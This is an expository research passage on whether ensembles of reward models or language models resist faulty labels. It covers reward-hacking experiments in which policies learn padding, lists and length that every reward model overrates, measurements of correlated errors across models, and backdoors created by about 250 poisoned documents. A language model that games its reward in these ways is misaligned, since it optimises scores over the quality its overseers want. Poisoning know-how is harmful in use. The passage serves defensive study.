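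In 2023, Coste and colleagues tested whether five reward models are harder to exploit than one. They compared three ways of combining the scores:

- the mean;
- the lowest of the five scores;
- the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance, which lowers the score of answers that the members disagree about.

The table applies these rules to three invented answers. The penalty is half of the variance.

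| Answer | Scores from five reward models | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Off-topic | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 2.2 | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.28 |
| Padded | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 1.00 |

One reward model badly overrates the off-topic answer, which ranks above the good answer under the mean but not under the other two rules. All five reward models overrate the padded answer, and it wins under every rule.

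Coste and colleagues treated the scores of a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true quality of answers, so that they didn't have to pay people to judge them. This model labelled 46,000 pairs of answers, and in some experiments they made 25% of the labels wrong. They then trained much smaller reward models, mostly with 44 million parameters, on these labels.

In the first test, a language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt, and the ensemble picked the one with the highest combined score. Compared with the average result for a single reward model, the ensembles improved true quality by up to about 30% with correct labels and about 75% with faulty ones, so they helped most when the data were faulty, as with image classifiers. With faulty labels, averaging the scores still led to reward hacking, and choosing from more answers eventually lowered the true quality, but the two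 more cautious rules for combining scores avoided this.

In the second test, the language model trained on the combined scores. The cautious rules alone reduced reward hacking, and combining them with a small penalty for drifting away from the original language model prevented it completely. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large to prevent reward hacking, and the language model then improved much less.

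These experiments are the most direct evidence that an ensemble can protect a language model against faulty labels, but the conditions were favourable because the wrong labels did not follow a human bias that all the reward models could learn. The reward models started from the same pretrained model and trained on the full set of faulty labels. They differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and the order of their training data, but these differences were enough to make them respond differently to individual errors.

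### Mistakes that all the reward models share

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, with up to 3 billion parameters. The copies started from different random weights and were trained on different samples of the same collection of web text. For each task, the researchers fine-tuned every copy five times, producing 25 reward models of each size.

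The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when one was used to select the best of several new answers, models with the same pretraining scored its selection higher than models with different pretraining did. They had inherited some of the same errors, so their scores were less useful for detecting answers it had overrated.

Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately worked better. In one test, a single reward model or an ensemble of five chose among summaries of Reddit posts. A larger reward model then compared the chosen summary with one from the original language model.

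| Chosen by | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| A single reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining, averaged | 87.3% |
| Five with separate pretraining, averaged | 90.0% |

Separate pretraining cut the losses by about a third, from 14.7% to 10%, while separate fine-tuning alone cut them by about a seventh. The choice between the mean, the median and more cautious rules made little difference.

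Even the separately pretrained ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking. When a language model was trained on their helpfulness scores, the share of its answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length and contained longer passages copied from the original posts. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which left fewer details that could be wrong. In each case, all the ensemble members gave the changed outputs higher scores.

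The members still had a lot in common, including their architecture, pretraining text and human preference data. The preference data could explain the longer summaries, because people had slightly favoured length and copying. It does not explain the lists so easily, since lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the language model drifts towards answers unlike any in the training data, where all the reward models make the same unjustified prediction.

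*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives this result a mathematical basis. As an ensemble grows, the language model trained on it approaches the behaviour favoured by the members' average score, including any bias the members share.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

An ensemble could instead combine language models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar such models are using only multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Counting all the questions would make any two good models look alike, because they would agree on the many that both got right.

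On a set of 14,042 questions with four options, when two of the 71 models tested both answered wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a second set, with 349 models and up to ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture. But Kim and colleagues also found a model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no public connection they knew of, that gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, so a vote that included both would effectively count one model twice.

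More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for the developer and the architecture. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with a different measure, which also uses the probability that a model gives to each option. They first calculate how often two models would agree if they were independent. For two models that are right 80% of the time on four-option questions, this is

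0.8 × 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2) / 3 = 65.3%

If the models actually agree 78% of the time, their similarity is (0.78 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.37. A value of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Similarity was higher in the more accurate groups.

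Errors in the benchmarks could explain part of this trend. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 20 of 1,000 four-option questions, and two strong models both give the true answer to those 20. The benchmark counts these as 20 shared mistakes. If both models also get another 40 questions wrong, and choose the same wrong answer on a third of those by chance, they appear to share 56% of their errors. For two weaker models that get 300 other questions wrong, the figure would be 38%. The stronger pair looks more alike even though neither pair shares real errors more often than chance would predict.

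Similarity between models can cause problems when one supervises another. Goel and colleagues found that language models used as judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after accounting for accuracy. When small models labelled the training data for larger ones, the larger models improved less on tasks where the two already made similar mistakes.

### Measurements from 2026

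Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel of models provides. If k members have an average error correlation of φ, the effective number of votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate. Their average correlation was 0.39, so they provided about 2.2 effective votes. Adding more members with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while a panel of independent members with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Kohli chose questions on which people often disagree and took the majority view of 100 annotators as correct, so some of the "errors" are defensible. But the panel also had only 2.0 effective votes on RewardBench, the test of preferences between answers.

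In forecasting, the models are even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Averaging three forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only 15% when the correlation is 0.77, compared with 53% when it is 0.2.

Average correlations can still make an ensemble look safer than it is. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reported that 37 models all failed on 160 of about 12,000 questions. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models from 21 providers were all wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so no vote among them could be right on those problems. That is 5.2%, whereas a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. With only 17 cases the estimate is imprecise,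 and a few wrong official answers would inflate it noticeably.

Chen also found that disagreements between models are hard to use. On a mixed set of questions, the best of 15 models answered 92.3% correctly, while 96.7% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. Four programs that tried to pick the right model for each question closed almost none of this gap.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested whether it helps to pair models from different families. They studied 15 open models with up to 405 billion parameters and measured how often two of them accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept a false claim with probability

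p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The main comparison used simple classifiers to extract each model's verdict from its internal activity rather than its written answers. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, joint acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula shows why the effect is small. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint acceptance from 9.8% to 8.2%. If each model instead accepted 15% of false claims and the correlation stayed at 0.36, joint acceptance would fall to 6.8%. A more accurate member from the same family can therefore be a better choice than a less accurate one from another family.

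Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, had more success by measuring differences between models directly. They collected the responses of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and used a file-compression program to compare them:

distance = (size of both texts compressed together − size of the smaller one) / size of the larger one

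Two responses that compress to 1,000 and 1,100 bytes separately and to 1,500 bytes together have a distance of 0.45. If they shared many phrases and compressed to 1,150 bytes together, the distance would be 0.14. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of the distance that text length and character frequencies explain.

Models whose responses were further apart shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated groups of benchmarks, though the association was modest (average correlation −0.22). Under majority vote, five-model ensembles selected for this diversity gave about 10% fewer wrong answers and slightly more correct answers than equally capable ensembles. Selecting models this way doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so a developer could use the method where reliable labels are scarce.

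None of these measurements involved injected faults. They show that separately developed models share errors, but not how many of those errors come from faulty training data. Difficult questions, similar training methods and misleading answer options could all contribute to the shared errors.

### What separate pretraining would cost

Pretraining the members on disjoint data is the surest way to stop a training data fault from reaching all of them, but this is rarely practical for language models. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 13-billion-parameter model needs 260 billion tokens. Five such models trained on disjoint data would need 1.3 trillion tokens and five times the computation of one model. If the developer divided 260 billion tokens among five models, each model's share would be enough for only 2.6 billion parameters.

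The results of Souly and colleagues suggest that splitting training data among even a few models might make backdoors harder to create. If a developer randomly divided a text collection with 250 poisoned documents among three models, each model would see about 83, fewer than the 100 that failed to create a backdoor. An attacker would need roughly three times as many documents. This estimate extrapolates from single models, and more complex backdoors may have different thresholds.

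Proving that 250 altered documents cannot change the ensemble's output would require a much finer division of the training data. A partition certificate would need at least 500 members and a unanimous vote. Dividing 260 billion tokens among 500 members would leave each with enough text to train a model of 26 million parameters, far smaller than any model in the poisoning study.

Disjoint data also protects only against faults confined to some of the documents. If many websites repeat the same false claim, every part of the collection will contain it. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models were trained on different samples of web text and still shared several mistakes.

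Fine-tuning models separately takes much less compute than pretraining them separately, and Coste and colleagues' experiments with 25% wrong labels show that it can help against scattered errors. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the compute further by giving a single reward model three output layers. This model worked about as well against reward hacking as three full reward models. But the three outputs share almost all of their weights, so an error in the shared part is likely to affect them all.

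Developers can also average the weights of several fine-tuned reward models into a single model, which takes no more compute to run than any one of the originals. Eisenstein and colleagues note that work on this method has used only members with the same pretraining. Averaging might cancel errors that differ between fine-tuning runs, but there is no obvious reason it would remove an error that all the members inherited from pretraining.

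Combining models from different developers avoids the cost of pretraining, because the developers have already paid for it. How well this protects against faulty data probably depends on where the faults are. Unless other developers train on its models' output, wrong answers in one company's private fine-tuning data should affect only that company's models, which the other members of the ensemble could outvote. Poisoned documents on the public web could reach every developer that collects the same pages. Souly and colleagues found that 250 such documents were enough to create a backdoor in models of every size they tested, so differences in size alone would not stop the members from learning the same backdoor.
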